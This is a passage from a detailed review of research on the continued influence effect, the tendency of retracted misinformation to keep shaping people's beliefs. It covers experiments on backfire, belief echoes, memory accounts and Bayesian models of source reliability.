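The chestnut tree is a better candidate for full correction. But equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out all but a negligible effect, were inconclusive for both the chestnut tree and the affair. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled all three experiments, they found no conclusive evidence of continued influence on either measure, and they suggest that the true effect may be very small.

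Earlier results on retracted claims about people are also mixed. Ecker and Rodricks told participants that a university student had slapped his girlfriend, and a retraction completely restored his reputation. But in another of Mickelberg's studies, a diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to count against a patient after it was retracted. She and her colleagues suggest that a false claim is harder to remove when it fits what people already believe, in this case a stigma about mental illness. It may also matter what the claim explains, since readers can still form a complete picture of John without the affair, but have no cause for the toxic fumes once they reject the claim about the paint.

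A claim's initial strength also mattered in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, a study of attitudes during the pandemic. After a correction, negative misinformation still influenced attitudes, while positive misinformation did not. The corrections reduced the impact of both equally, but the negative messages had moved people further to begin with, so some of their effect remained. Reporting only whether a significant effect remained would make it look as if people resist corrections of negative misinformation.

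### People who reject the retraction

Because r describes group averages, an r of 0.33 could arise if a third of the participants think the retraction is false and the others stop relying on the claim entirely. The effect would then be mostly due to distrust rather than to memory or reasoning, and distrusting a retraction can be sensible if its source is unreliable.

O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) argue that a failure to accept retractions contributes to the continued influence effect. The usual check in these experiments tests only whether participants remember the retraction, not whether they believe it. Nearly all of Johnson and Seifert's participants who read a correction remembered it, but a reader can remember that an investigator said the closet was empty and still suspect that he was lying to protect someone.

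Doubt about the correction can't fully explain the effect, at least for belief perseverance. In the firefighter experiments, nobody voiced any doubt about the debriefing, yet about 70% of the effect survived. In the shopping-centre study, by contrast, four of the eight people who still believed the false memory thought their relative was mistaken.

If researchers drop everyone who rejects the retraction to see whether the effect disappears, the groups become harder to compare. People who already found careless storage plausible are probably more likely to reject the retraction, so removing them leaves a corrected group that was less inclined to blame the paint to begin with. The never-told group would still include such people, because they had no retraction to reject. The remaining readers could then appear fully corrected even if the claim still influenced them. A better design would measure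 beforehand how plausible participants find the explanation and how much they trust the source.

### Answers from people who don't know

Connor Desai worries that the questions themselves prompt some of the answers. This concern applies especially to people who accept a bare retraction and no longer know what caused the event. In the conference poster *Let Me Tell You That I Don't Know*, Newman and Mayo (2025) ask whether the continued influence effect is so common because of how researchers measure it. They found that including an "I don't know" option shows more accurately whether people recognize that they lack the relevant knowledge.

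This is a serious objection to many of the scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 5 could mean "I have no idea" or "about as likely as not", and a researcher will count both as partial belief. But choosing "I don't know" does not by itself show that the misinformation has lost its influence. Someone who chooses it may still put more money on paint than on any other cause if asked to bet.

The French replication by Laurent and colleagues hints that the format cannot explain the whole effect. Their participants could express ignorance by spreading their points evenly over the possible answers. People who had never received the misinformation came close to an even spread, while those who had read it and then a correction still leaned towards it, though the samples were small.

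### Older readers

*The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) tested whether age makes retractions less effective, using retracted claims about the cause of an event. It tested 259 people aged 21 to 79 online and 143 people aged 56 to 92 in person. In the online sample, age had no significant effect after controlling for how well people had absorbed the material. In the in-person sample, retractions became less effective at advanced ages.

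The two results may be compatible, because the online sample had nobody over 79. People in their eighties who take part in online studies may also be unusually healthy, and the different settings make the results hard to compare directly. For most of adult life, the study gives little reason to expect corrections to work less well on older readers who took in the story as well as younger ones did.

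### Partial correction is not backfire

A correction can remove only part of the misinformation's effect on belief (partial correction, r between 0 and 1), or it can return people to the never-told level (r of 0). It backfires if people believe the claim more than they would have without the correction (r above 1). Partial correction is by far the most common result in the averages above. People sometimes mistake it for backfire, because in both cases belief in the claim is higher than if they had never heard it.

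Chan and Albarracín write that a negative value on their combined measure would signal backfire, but the value can also be negative when a correction reduces belief. Suppose that misinformation raises agreement with a claim by 40 points and a correction lowers it by 10. The persistence effect is then 30 points. The combined measure averages the correction's effect (+10) with the persistence effect (counted as −30), which gives −10.

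Backfire became widely known through a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that the weapons had existed. The effect has not held up well as a general rule. Wood and Porter (2019) looked for it on dozens of political issues, including highly polarized ones, and found no correction that produced it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, calls such effects "fairly rare".

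A correction could also spread a claim to people who had never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested this in an experiment with about 600 people, who read reports with or without a false claim and with or without a correction. Among those who answered straight away, the correction's average effect was much stronger than the difference between its effects on people who had seen the claim and people who had not. That result would be unlikely if the correction had reduced reliance on the claim in the first group and increased it in the second.

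Belief can also fall after a correction and then rise again over the following weeks, which researchers call belief regression. It limits how long a correction lasts, but it counts as backfire only if belief ends up higher than it would have been without the correction.

Results outside the laboratory are fairly encouraging. van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They also report that corrections worked equally well whether their tone was neutral, affirming or uncivil, and whether they seemed to come from another user or an algorithm. Overall, they conclude that debunking reduces misperceptions but does not eliminate them.

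### Belief echoes

Misinformation might still affect how people feel after a correction has completely changed what they believe. Thorson (2016) named this a belief echo. In her experiments, people read an accusation against a fictional politician, such as having accepted donations from a convicted felon. Those who then read a correction still rated the politician lower than people who had never read the accusation. Thorson argues that this happens even when people fully believe the correction.

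She proposes two ways an echo can arise. The accusation may cause a negative feeling stronger than the relief from the correction. Or people may reason that a politician who attracts such accusations has probably done something else wrong. This reasoning can be sound, because if dishonest politicians attract more false accusations than honest ones, even a disproved accusation is weak evidence of dishonesty.

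According to Mickelberg and colleagues, the lower ratings appeared only when the politician belonged to the party the participant opposed. This makes an echo seem less like an automatic effect of hearing something bad. Participants may have already expected the other party to be dishonest, and the accusation gave them a reason to think about it.

The experiments with John are a partial test, because he belonged to no party and participants rated both his likability and the claim. For the affair, about 20% of the damage to his likability remained after the retraction, but only 6% of the effect on reliance on the claim. For the dog, the figures were 21% and 12%. We would expect this pattern from an echo, although the reliance score mixes questions about what John did with judgments such as whether he should be ashamed. For the chestnut tree there was no echo, and John ended up slightly more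 likable than if nobody had accused him. The apparent lasting damage to his likability in the other two cases is too uncertain to count as a replication, because it was statistically significant only for the dog.

Misinformation generally changes attitudes much less than beliefs, according to van der Linden and colleagues, so an echo, the attitude change that remains after a correction, may be a large share of a small effect. It could still matter in a close election, but researchers who measure only whether people believe the accusation would miss it and record the correction as a complete success.

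## Why memory keeps retracted information in use

People often rely on a claim even though they remember its retraction, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Psychologists have two main accounts. One is that the problem arises when a person reads the retraction, and the other is that it arises later, when they have to make a judgment.

### Updating and retrieval

Someone who reads about an event builds a situation model, which is a mental representation of the event, its causes and its consequences. For the warehouse story, the model might include paint burning in a closet, oily smoke and an owner who will have trouble with his insurer. It can also include feelings, such as anger at the owner.

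According to the model-updating account, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow proposed with their first experiments, readers do not fully revise this model when they read the retraction. They may remove the paint from the model but still think of the owner as careless, or keep the paint because nothing else explains the smoke. They then answer later questions using a model that still contains part of the misinformation.

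On the retrieval-failure account, readers store both the claim and its retraction. A question about the smoke brings the claim to mind automatically, but recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* notes that people can remember the claim about paint in the closet without remembering that it was false, but remembering the retraction also reminds them of the claim. The claim therefore becomes more familiar than its retraction, and people may take familiarity as a sign of truth.

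Nearly all of Johnson and Seifert's participants recalled the retraction when a question about corrections prompted them to. This is compatible with the retrieval-failure account, because a question about toxic fumes gives no such prompt.

Both accounts could be partly right, and a retraction that someone never worked into their understanding of the event is probably also harder to recall. But the accounts lead to different predictions about a warning that comes after readers have settled on an interpretation. It should do little if the problem arises during reading, but it should still help if the problem arises at retrieval, provided that people remember the warning when they make the judgment.

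The two explanations also predict different effects when a correction repeats the claim. If familiarity is the problem, the repetition could do harm. If readers fail to update their mental model, it could help them notice that the claim conflicts with the correction.

### Learning too late who was speaking

Hey and colleagues tested the model-updating account by questioning people about their situation models while they read, which they believe nobody in the field had done before. The 435 participants, recruited in the UK and aged 18 to 32, read the waterworks story, in which one man accuses a company of deliberately dumping toxic waste and another later clears the company.

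Each speaker was described as either a journalist, with an example of his accurate reporting, or a blogger who had once shared something false or misleading. Half of the participants read these descriptions just before the statements. The other half first saw only the speakers' names, and read the descriptions after answering questions about the statements. Combining the two kinds of accuser, two kinds of retractor and two times of disclosure gave eight groups.

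Participants answered the same nine questions right after the accusation and again right after the retraction. They gave their own views on matters such as the health risk from the water and the likely legal consequences. Raters who did not know the hypotheses scored how far each open-ended answer agreed with the accusation. In a separate test with 127 people, the nine answers were enough to identify whether each person had read the accusation, the retraction or neither.

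After the story, participants spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*. They then rated six statements that repeated the accusation or followed from it. Hey and colleagues used these ratings to measure continued influence.

When participants knew in advance how credible the speakers were, they relied more on the accusation if a journalist had made it and less if a journalist had retracted it. These two effects were about equally strong. When participants learned about the speakers only afterwards, neither speaker's credibility had a detectable effect. For each speaker, the data were five to six times more probable if credibility made no difference than if it did.

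This is more surprising for the accuser than for the retractor. Participants in the late groups learned that the accuser was an unreliable blogger before they read the retraction, and could have used this to decide whom to believe, but apparently did not. They had also accepted the accusation about as readily as people who knew it came from a journalist. Readers seem to trust an unknown speaker by default, at least when a news report quotes him.

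Hey and colleagues then estimated how credibility affected the final ratings in the groups that knew about it early. The table gives standardized path coefficients, which estimate how much of the effect went through each situation model.

| Path to the final ratings | Accuser's credibility | Retractor's credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Through the original model only | 0.17 | – |
| Through the original model, then the updated one | 0.08 | – |
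| Through the updated model only | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Through neither model | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Total | 0.35 | −0.32 |

The 0.02 is the product of two coefficients in the study, and the first column does not add up exactly because of rounding.

According to the study's summary, the updated model fully accounted for the accuser's effect and partly for the retractor's. The coefficients support a weaker claim. The two situation models together accounted for most of the accuser's effect, but about half of it went from the original model to the final ratings without passing through the updated one. "Fully" here means that the remaining effect of 0.07 was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.19, so it could be more than half of the total. For the retractor, three quarters of the effect went through neither model.

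### What the updated model leaves unexplained

Hey and colleagues acknowledge that their account alone cannot explain all of this. They suggest that participants separately remembered how credible the retractor was and considered it when making their final ratings, which would mean that retrieval matters too. They have no explanation for why participants did this for the retractor but not for the accuser.

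The original model also predicted the final ratings about as well as the updated one. The retraction seems to have led readers to form a second version of events without erasing the first, and both versions then influenced their judgments. This is similar to Kendeou and O'Brien's earlier Knowledge Revision Components framework, in which people cannot delete what they have learned, and old and new information compete to come to mind.

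Unexpectedly, participants' original model also predicted their updated one only when they knew about the speakers early. In the late groups, people who had strongly accepted the accusation were not detectably more likely to keep believing it after the retraction. Hey and colleagues suggest that these readers had less to guide them and resolved the contradiction in more individual ways.

The experiment is good evidence that what people know while they read matters, but weaker evidence against retrieval failure. A late description could affect the final ratings only if it came to mind 45 minutes after the story. The study cannot show whether it did, because participants had the descriptions in front of them when they rated the speakers' credibility at the end. Hey and colleagues accept that people may not have recalled the descriptions, but consider it highly unlikely.

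Answering the nine questions may also have made the late descriptions less effective. Participants had just written down what they thought had happened and what would follow from it, and in the firefighter experiments people who wrote an explanation kept more of a discredited belief. Someone who glances at a news story and learns a minute later that its source is unreliable may find it easier to change their mind.

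Finally, the experiment varied credibility but only measured the situation models. The link between the models and the final ratings is therefore a correlation, and it may arise partly because the two sets of questions covered similar things.

### Eye movements and brain potentials

Two other studies looked for signs of these processes while people were reading or remembering. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 74 students as they read twelve short news stories. Each story had two passages. The first gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a bushfire. The second passage had three versions. One did not challenge this cause. Another reported that lightning had started the fire. The third reminded readers of the arson report, said that the authorities had ruled it out, and then gave lightning as the cause.

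Students later rated statements that would make sense if the original cause were true, such as "It would be lawful to punish someone for the fire." The first column of numbers below gives the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second passage | Reliance on the original cause | Recalled the new cause | Mentioned that the cause had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | – | – |
| New cause only | 0.55 | 65% | 32% |
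| Reminder, denial and new cause | 0.49 | 77% | 53% |

Students spent longer on passages with a correction, even after allowing for length, but less time on the surrounding details. They seem to have concentrated on the new cause, perhaps because each passage stayed on screen for a limited time. They read faster when the correction included a reminder (219 words per minute compared with 210), which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the reminder made the new information easier to integrate.

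Wong and colleagues reach a mixed verdict on the two accounts. If people fail to combine a correction with what they read earlier, those with more working memory (the capacity to hold and process information over a short time) should rely less on the original cause. Working memory did not predict this reliance, and they count that against explanations based on a failure to integrate information. However, their working-memory tests had low reliability (0.31 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. If familiarity were the problem, repeating the original cause might be expected to increase reliance on it, but it did not.

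The link between eye movements and later judgments is also hard to interpret. Students who read more slowly relied less on the original cause if they got no reminder, but more if they got one. Slow reading might reflect careful revision in the first case and confusion in the second, though Wong and colleagues rightly treat this explanation as tentative.

Brydges, Gordon and Ecker (2020), in *Electrophysiological correlates of the continued influence effect of misinformation*, measured event-related potentials, brief changes in electrical activity at the scalp after a person sees or hears something. Retracted misinformation produced a more negative response than correctly accepted true information over the front of the head after 300 to 500 milliseconds, and a more positive response over the left side towards the back after 450 to 600 milliseconds.

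Brydges and colleagues conclude that people may rely on retracted misinformation because they recollect it particularly strongly, apparently after failing to integrate the retraction into their mental model. This favours the model-updating account of how the problem originates, but they measured brain activity during remembering and had to infer what had gone wrong during reading. If strong recollection made people rely on a claim, one might also expect the brain response to differ between misinformation that participants accepted and misinformation that they rejected, but it did not. This exploratory study is not enough to decide between the accounts.

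### Why another cause helps

When a retraction removes the only known cause of a fire, the reader can no longer explain the smoke and explosions. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, people with such an incomplete model of an event continue to use the misinformation to make sense of it. An alternative explanation fills the gap, which would explain why the arson evidence in Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiment reduced inferences about flammable goods much more than a retraction alone did.

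The arson evidence changed how readers explained the fire, but the same readers went on mentioning the paint and cylinders. This fits the idea that the old information stays in memory.

The retrieval-failure account can also explain why alternative explanations help. Someone who knows about the gasoline-soaked rags has another answer that may come to mind when they are asked about the smoke. The success of alternative explanations is a sound basis for advice about corrections, but it does not show which account is right.

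If people keep using retracted information because rejecting it would leave a gap in their understanding of a story, misinformation should persist less when nothing else in the story depends on it. Mickelberg and colleagues discuss this as a possible reason why studies of impressions of people have had mixed results.

Retracted information often keeps some influence even when the correction gives an alternative explanation. In the eye-movement study, every correction named a new cause, but reliance on the original one fell only from 0.70 to 0.55, or to 0.49 with a reminder. The study had no group that was never told the original cause, so we don't know how far reliance could have fallen.

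### Reminders of the original claim

In the eye-movement study, the passage with a reminder of the false claim reduced reliance on the original cause by 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the passage without one. That reduction is about 40% larger, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Researchers used to worry that repeating a false claim to correct it would instead make people believe it more.

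Some of that improvement may be due to a clearer retraction rather than the reminder itself. The passage with the reminder also said that the authorities had ruled out arson, while the passage without it said that lightning had started the fire but never explicitly denied arson.

*Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* (Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of reminder in three experiments. Participants first saw real and fake headlines. They later saw a reminder of each one, followed by a fact-checked headline with the correct details. A complete reminder repeated the whole headline, while a partial reminder left out the critical detail, which participants were asked to recall.

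In the first experiment, participants remembered the correct details less well than those of new headlines that had no fake version, but complete reminders impaired memory less than partial ones. In the second, participants had seen the fake news fewer times and the correction came after a delay. Partial reminders then led to better memory for the correct details than for new headlines. The third experiment suggested that the number of earlier exposures mattered and the delay did not.

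A complete reminder thus seems better for a claim that people have seen often, and a partial reminder for one they barely remember. Kemp and colleagues explain this by how strongly each reminder reactivates the memory of the claim, since people need that memory to connect the claim with its correction. In all three experiments, participants' memory and judgments of accuracy were better when they recollected both the fake news and its correction. This is consistent with the idea that connecting the two helps, but the correlation could also arise because some headlines are more memorable and some people have better memories.

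### Why explaining the mistake may not help

A bare retraction leaves people wondering why anyone made the earlier statement, so a correction might also work better if it explains how the misinformation came about. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested this with 365 Americans who read the warehouse story as a series of tweets. One group read no correction, and a second read a simple one. A third read a correction that also said the false report had been an honest mistake, and a fourth read one that said it had been a deliberate lie.

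All three corrections worked about equally well. Corrected participants blamed the paint and gas cylinders roughly a third as often as uncorrected ones. The experiment had no group that was never told about these materials, but such a group could not have made fewer than zero references to them, so r was at most about a third. Between 23% and 28% of corrected participants recalled the correction and still blamed the materials at least once.

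The experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit from explaining the mistake. A correction with an explanation could have led to anything from 44% fewer references to 32% more than a simple correction. A second experiment also found no benefit from explanations, but it had only about 20 people in each group.

Connor Desai and Reimers think their results fit neither account, since a more detailed correction should be easier both to integrate and to recall. But the model-updating account does not clearly imply that every detail helps. Learning that somebody lied about the paint explains the false report but not the smoke. Connor Desai and Reimers also point out that explaining the lie could backfire by making readers wonder whether the person correcting it is lying too.

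Earlier results were similar. Bush, Johnson and Seifert tested corrections that helped explain the false report, for instance by adding that an expected delivery of paint and gas cylinders had not arrived. These were only slightly more effective than corrections without an explanation. Green and Donahue told readers that a report's author had either made it up or made a mistake. Readers thought less of the author who had lied, but the report continued to influence their beliefs equally in both cases.

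The second experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers used the warehouse fire story and another about a van that crashed on the way back from a music festival, supposedly because the driver had been drinking. Corrected participants blamed drinking for the crash only 5% to 9% as often as uncorrected participants did, but they blamed the paint and gas for the fire 29% to 45% as often.

The two stories had the same structure, and Connor Desai and Reimers did not expect the difference. Perhaps readers can easily think of other reasons a van might leave the road, such as a tired driver or a burst tyre, and so fill the gap themselves. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the warehouse fire story, which many of these experiments have used.

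### Discomfort as a reason to keep the claim

The two memory accounts describe a failure to revise or recall information. Susmann and Wegener suggested in 2022 that motivation also plays a part, because giving up a retracted claim is uncomfortable and people keep using it partly to avoid that discomfort. A reader may be able to imagine the warehouse without the paint but dislike being left with an unexplained fire.

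This differs from protecting one's self-image, because people can dislike a contradiction or an unfinished story even when they have no personal stake in it. The account could therefore also help explain why the observers in the 1975 experiment with suicide notes kept their beliefs.

Discomfort could explain many of the findings as well as memory does. An alternative explanation gives people a complete story again, so they have less reason to feel uncomfortable. A claim from an unreliable blogger may be easier to give up because readers never relied on it much. Neither Hey and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues measured discomfort, so we can't tell from their experiments how much it contributed. Discomfort may also work through the situation model, since someone who dislikes the gap has a reason not to revise the model fully.

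### When to warn and what to put in a correction

On the model-updating account, a warning works best before the claim, when people can still keep the claim out of their situation model or accept it only provisionally. The early disclosures in the waterworks experiment support this. But an earlier study by Hey and colleagues found that low credibility alone did not eliminate continued influence. Misinformation can also have a lasting effect on people who were given a general warning that it tends to persist, as Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) note in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that inoculation, which prepares people in advance to resist misleading claims, reduces the effect.

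A warning that comes after a claim should be less effective if people have already built a mental model around the claim. The late disclosures in the waterworks experiment had no detectable effect, although participants received them well before the final ratings. If retrieval is the problem, a late warning might still work when it comes just before a judgment and reminds people of the retraction. There is some evidence that late suspicion can help. Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson found that people were less influenced by inadmissible evidence when they had reason to distrust the motives for presenting it. Hey and colleagues suggest repeating the claim when revealing that its source is unreliable, so that people connect the two, but they did not test this.

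Timing matters less when a correction gives the real cause, because people can replace the false claim with the new explanation. Such a correction should usually repeat the claim, say clearly that it is false and then give the real cause. This is possible only if somebody knows the cause. An investigator who has ruled out paint but does not yet know what burned can still deny the report clearly, but readers will be left without an explanation for the fire.

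## When continued influence is the rational response

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that keeping some belief in a retracted claim can be the correct response, whereas both memory accounts treat continued reliance on the claim as a mistake. Someone who hears an accusation and then a denial has heard two people disagree, and it isn't obvious that the second should be believed over the first.

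They start from the fact that a retraction is itself testimony. Somebody tells the reader that the closet was empty, and the reader can't check this any more than the original report about paint. An earlier conference version, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2019), points out that people who call the effect a bias assume that new information should always replace old information and that the retraction is known to be true.

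Sources can also be wrong. An investigator may look in the wrong closet, and a company's spokesman may lie. How far a denial should lower belief in a claim therefore depends on how reliable the person denying it is compared with the person who made it.

Finally, the second speaker usually knows what the first one said. The two may work for the same broadcaster or be the same person. Their statements are then not independent evidence, and a listener who treats them as independent will get the wrong answer.

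If all this is right, a listener who follows Bayes' rule need not return to the starting belief after a retraction. Some continued influence is therefore not by itself proof of an error, but people who show the effect could still be making one.

### The network

Connor Desai and colleagues express the argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. One variable is the hypothesis, for instance that carelessly stored paint fed the fire. Each speaker adds two more, their reliability and their report. Arrows run from the hypothesis and the speaker's reliability to that speaker's report, since what people say depends on both the facts and their honesty and competence. Another arrow runs from the first report to the second, because the second speaker has heard the first.

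We also have to specify what an unreliable speaker does. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) explains a simple model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. A source's reliability is then the probability that its report depends on the truth at all.

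Suppose that source A is reliable with probability a and otherwise asserts or denies the hypothesis with equal probability. If the hypothesis is true, A asserts it with probability a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2. If it is false, A asserts it with probability (1 − a)/2. The likelihood ratio of A's assertion is therefore (1 + a)/(1 − a). By the same reasoning, a denial from a source B with reliability b has a likelihood ratio of (1 − b)/(1 + b), if B is independent of A.

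### A denial from a less reliable source

The reader in the earlier example gives the hypothesis about flammable goods a probability of 0.2. Source A, with a reliability of 0.8, reports paint in the closet. The likelihood ratio is 1.8/0.2 = 9, so the reader's belief rises to 0.69, as before.

Source B, with a reliability of 0.5, then denies it. The likelihood ratio of the denial is 0.5/1.5, or one third, which lowers the odds from 2.25 to 0.75 and belief from 0.69 to 0.43. Residual influence is (0.43 − 0.2)/(0.69 − 0.2), or about 0.46, even though the reader has made no error. If B were independent of A and equally reliable, the ratio would be one ninth and belief would return to exactly 0.2.

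The reader should also revise her trust in the speakers. Her trust in A had already fallen from 0.8 to 0.62 when A made the report, because the claim was improbable. B's denial contradicts that report, so A and B can't both be reliable. There is now a 38% chance that A is reliable, a 38% chance that B is, and a 24% chance that neither is. The claim is true if A is reliable and false if B is, and if neither is, its probability goes back to 0.2. The overall probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.38 + 0.24 × 0.2, or 0.43 again.

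This affects how to interpret experiments in which the never-told group also reads the denial. A reader who hears only B's denial should go from 0.2 down to 0.08, while one who also hears A's report should end at 0.43. Even if B were as reliable as A, the two readers should still differ, ending at 0.03 and 0.2. A perfect Bayesian would therefore show a continued influence effect in such an experiment, unless the retraction gave her reason to disregard A's report altogether. In the warehouse story it arguably does, because the investigator withdraws his own report. It is less clear that she has such a reason when a rival speaker simply disagrees.

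### When the second speaker has heard the first

Continued influence can be rational even when the sources are independent. In the example above, A and B are independent, but belief stays at 0.43 because B is less reliable. Madsen and colleagues are not quite right that continued influence is irrational only if the sources are entirely independent, or that it is "entirely rational" if one takes their dependence into account.

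Dependence can also push belief in either direction. Suppose that B has a reliability of 0.8, like A, but has heard A's report and does not flip a coin when unreliable. If B is a spokesman who, when unreliable, denies nine accusations out of ten, the likelihood ratio of a denial (its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false) is 0.18/0.98, and belief falls only to 0.29. If B is instead a colleague of A who, when unreliable, repeats what A said nine times out of ten, a denial is surprising. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.82, and belief should fall to about 0.05, well below where it started.

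Madsen and colleagues cite a correction from a reporter at the same network as the original speaker as a typical case of a correction that depends on its source. If reporters tend to back their colleagues, such a correction deserves more weight than one from an outsider. Knowing that two speakers are linked is therefore not enough to justify continued influence without also knowing how they are linked.

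### Withdrawing the evidence

A retraction can also concern A's evidence instead of the closet. Suppose the reader is told that A never looked inside and answered at random. If this is true, A's report was worthless and the right belief is 0.2. If the reader gives the retraction a probability of 0.95, and thinks A told the truth if it is false, her belief should be 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24.

Residual influence is now only about 0.08. For retractions of this kind, it equals the reader's remaining trust in A divided by her trust before the retraction, here 0.05/0.62. Half of the misinformation's effect would survive only if she still gave A a 31% chance of having told the truth.

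Belief perseverance is hard to explain as rational doubt about corrections. In the first firefighter experiment, 71% of the effect survived the debriefing. For rational doubt to account for this, participants would have had to keep about 71% of their original trust in the two cases, yet none of them voiced any doubt about the debriefing. Rational doubt is a much more plausible explanation for news stories with conflicting speakers than for experiments in which people accept that the evidence was made up.

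### What 101 people believed

Madsen and colleagues recruited 101 participants online to test whether people reason this way. Each read four short news reports, including one about a car accident that a police officer attributed to a drunk or speeding driver. In one group's reports, the same person made and retracted the accusation. In another's, someone else retracted it. A control group read circumstantial information instead of the accusation.

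Before the stories, participants rated how reliable the sources were. They also answered six questions about each report, such as how likely a reliable or an unreliable source would be to make a false statement. The researchers used the average answers to fill in the network, then compared its output with what participants believed at the end.

Given these answers, the model implied that belief should stay above its starting level after the retraction and that trust in the speakers should fall. In this sense, participants endorsed the assumptions that make continued influence rational. Their trust in contradicted speakers did fall. The model also implied that the second of two speakers should lose more trust than the first, but the data were about seven times more probable if participants trusted the two equally.

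Whether people showed the continued influence effect depended on the question. On a seven-point scale, participants who had read an accusation and its retraction agreed more than the control group did with statements that fitted the accusation, in all four stories. When asked directly how likely the accusation was to be true, they gave lower probabilities than the control group, and lower than the model's starting probability. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should have gone on believing the accusation but did not.

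The result is an odd defence of continued influence because the model concerns how probable the accusation is, and there was no continued influence on that measure. The effect appeared in the agreement ratings, which the model doesn't cover and which may partly reflect how well a statement fits the story.

Two features of the design also weaken the evidence. Madsen and colleagues chose the four stories from eight pilot versions because they produced the largest continued influence effects, so finding the effect in all four was to be expected. It is also unclear what the control group read. According to the description of the method, it read no accusation, but the researchers calculated the starting beliefs as if it had heard one report supporting the accusation. If it heard none, the starting beliefs in the model are too low.

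The journal article by Connor Desai and colleagues, which also has 101 participants and seems to use the same data, adds an analysis of individuals. On average, participants endorsed the necessary assumptions, showed the standard effect and reduced their trust in sources that contradicted each other. Many individuals also endorsed the assumptions, but "very few" could carry out the complex update that the model requires.

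### Why a matching average is not enough

This last finding matters more than the agreement on average, because a group's average belief can match the Bayesian answer even if no one in the group reasons that way. In the example with a less reliable denier, the correct belief is 0.43. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 46 ignore the denial and stay at 0.69, while 54 accept it fully and return to 0.2. Their average belief is 0.43, although none of them individually holds the correct belief.

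Averaging the inputs can also make readers who follow Bayes' rule perfectly fail this test. Suppose one reader is certain that B is reliable and another is certain that B answers at random. Under Bayes' rule, the first ends at 0 and the second at 0.69, for an average of about 0.35. But their average trust in B is 0.5, and a model that uses that average predicts 0.43.

The remedy is to build a separate network for each person, as Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) did in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*. They asked 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans about Henry Light, a fictional politician whom one prosecutor accuses of taking a bribe and another clears. Light was described as a Democrat, as a Republican or with no party given. Participants estimated the probability that he took the bribe before the accusation, after it and after the correction. At each stage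 they also said how reliable the prosecutor was and how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to make the accusation.

The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about eight percentage points, and after the correction belief no longer differed significantly from its starting level. This was true whether or not Light belonged to the participant's own party. After the accusation, participants' beliefs changed less than their own networks predicted, but after the correction their beliefs did not differ significantly from the predictions. Sanna and colleagues found no continued influence effect and see the results as evidence of rational updating.

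Because belief rose by only eight points, the correction had little to undo, and the study cannot rule out that a large share of the effect remained. When Light belonged to the opposing party, for example, average belief after the correction differed by about three points from average belief before the accusation. That is over a third of the original effect, although a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

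The correlation of 0.51 between predicted and actual beliefs is weaker support for the model at the level of individuals than it seems, because each prediction starts from that person's own prior. Someone who thinks all politicians take bribes will start with a high belief, so her predicted belief will be high, and her final belief will probably be high too, even if she ignores both prosecutors. A better test would be whether the networks predict how much each person's belief changed. Sanna and colleagues note that internal consistency in updating is not the same as rationality, because people may still reason inconsistently at various stages.

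### Trust in the person who corrects

If people keep believing a claim because they doubt its retraction, a more credible retractor should make them believe the retraction more and therefore rely on the claim less. Ecker and Antonio (2021) measured both effects in *Can you believe it?*. In their first experiment, 53 Australian students read short news reports with a claim and, in most cases, a retraction. One report blamed a mining company for killing fish in a river, and a named person then said that there had been no contamination from mining. This person's expertise and trustworthiness varied between the reports. The table shows average reliance on the original claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

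| Source of the retraction | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.31 |
| Little expertise, untrustworthy | 5.04 |
| Expert, untrustworthy | 5.19 |
| Little expertise, trustworthy | 4.37 |
| Expert, trustworthy | 4.33 |
| Highest ratings on both | 4.55 |

Only retractions from trustworthy people reduced reliance on the claim. This fits the model if an untrustworthy person would have denied the claim anyway, because the denial then carries little information. Expertise made no detectable difference, which fits less well. A liar's knowledge shouldn't matter, but an honest person who knows about water contamination is more reliable than one who doesn't, and the scores of 4.33 and 4.37 give no sign that readers took this into account. Ecker and Antonio suggest that people may not have paid much attention to expertise.

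Students who believed a retraction more also relied less on the original claim, as the model implies. The model also implies that a source's trustworthiness affects reasoning by changing belief in the retraction. Trustworthiness did change how students reasoned about the event, but their belief in the retraction did not differ detectably between sources. The belief ratings may be poor evidence, however, because students gave them after answering the other questions and could have adjusted them to match.

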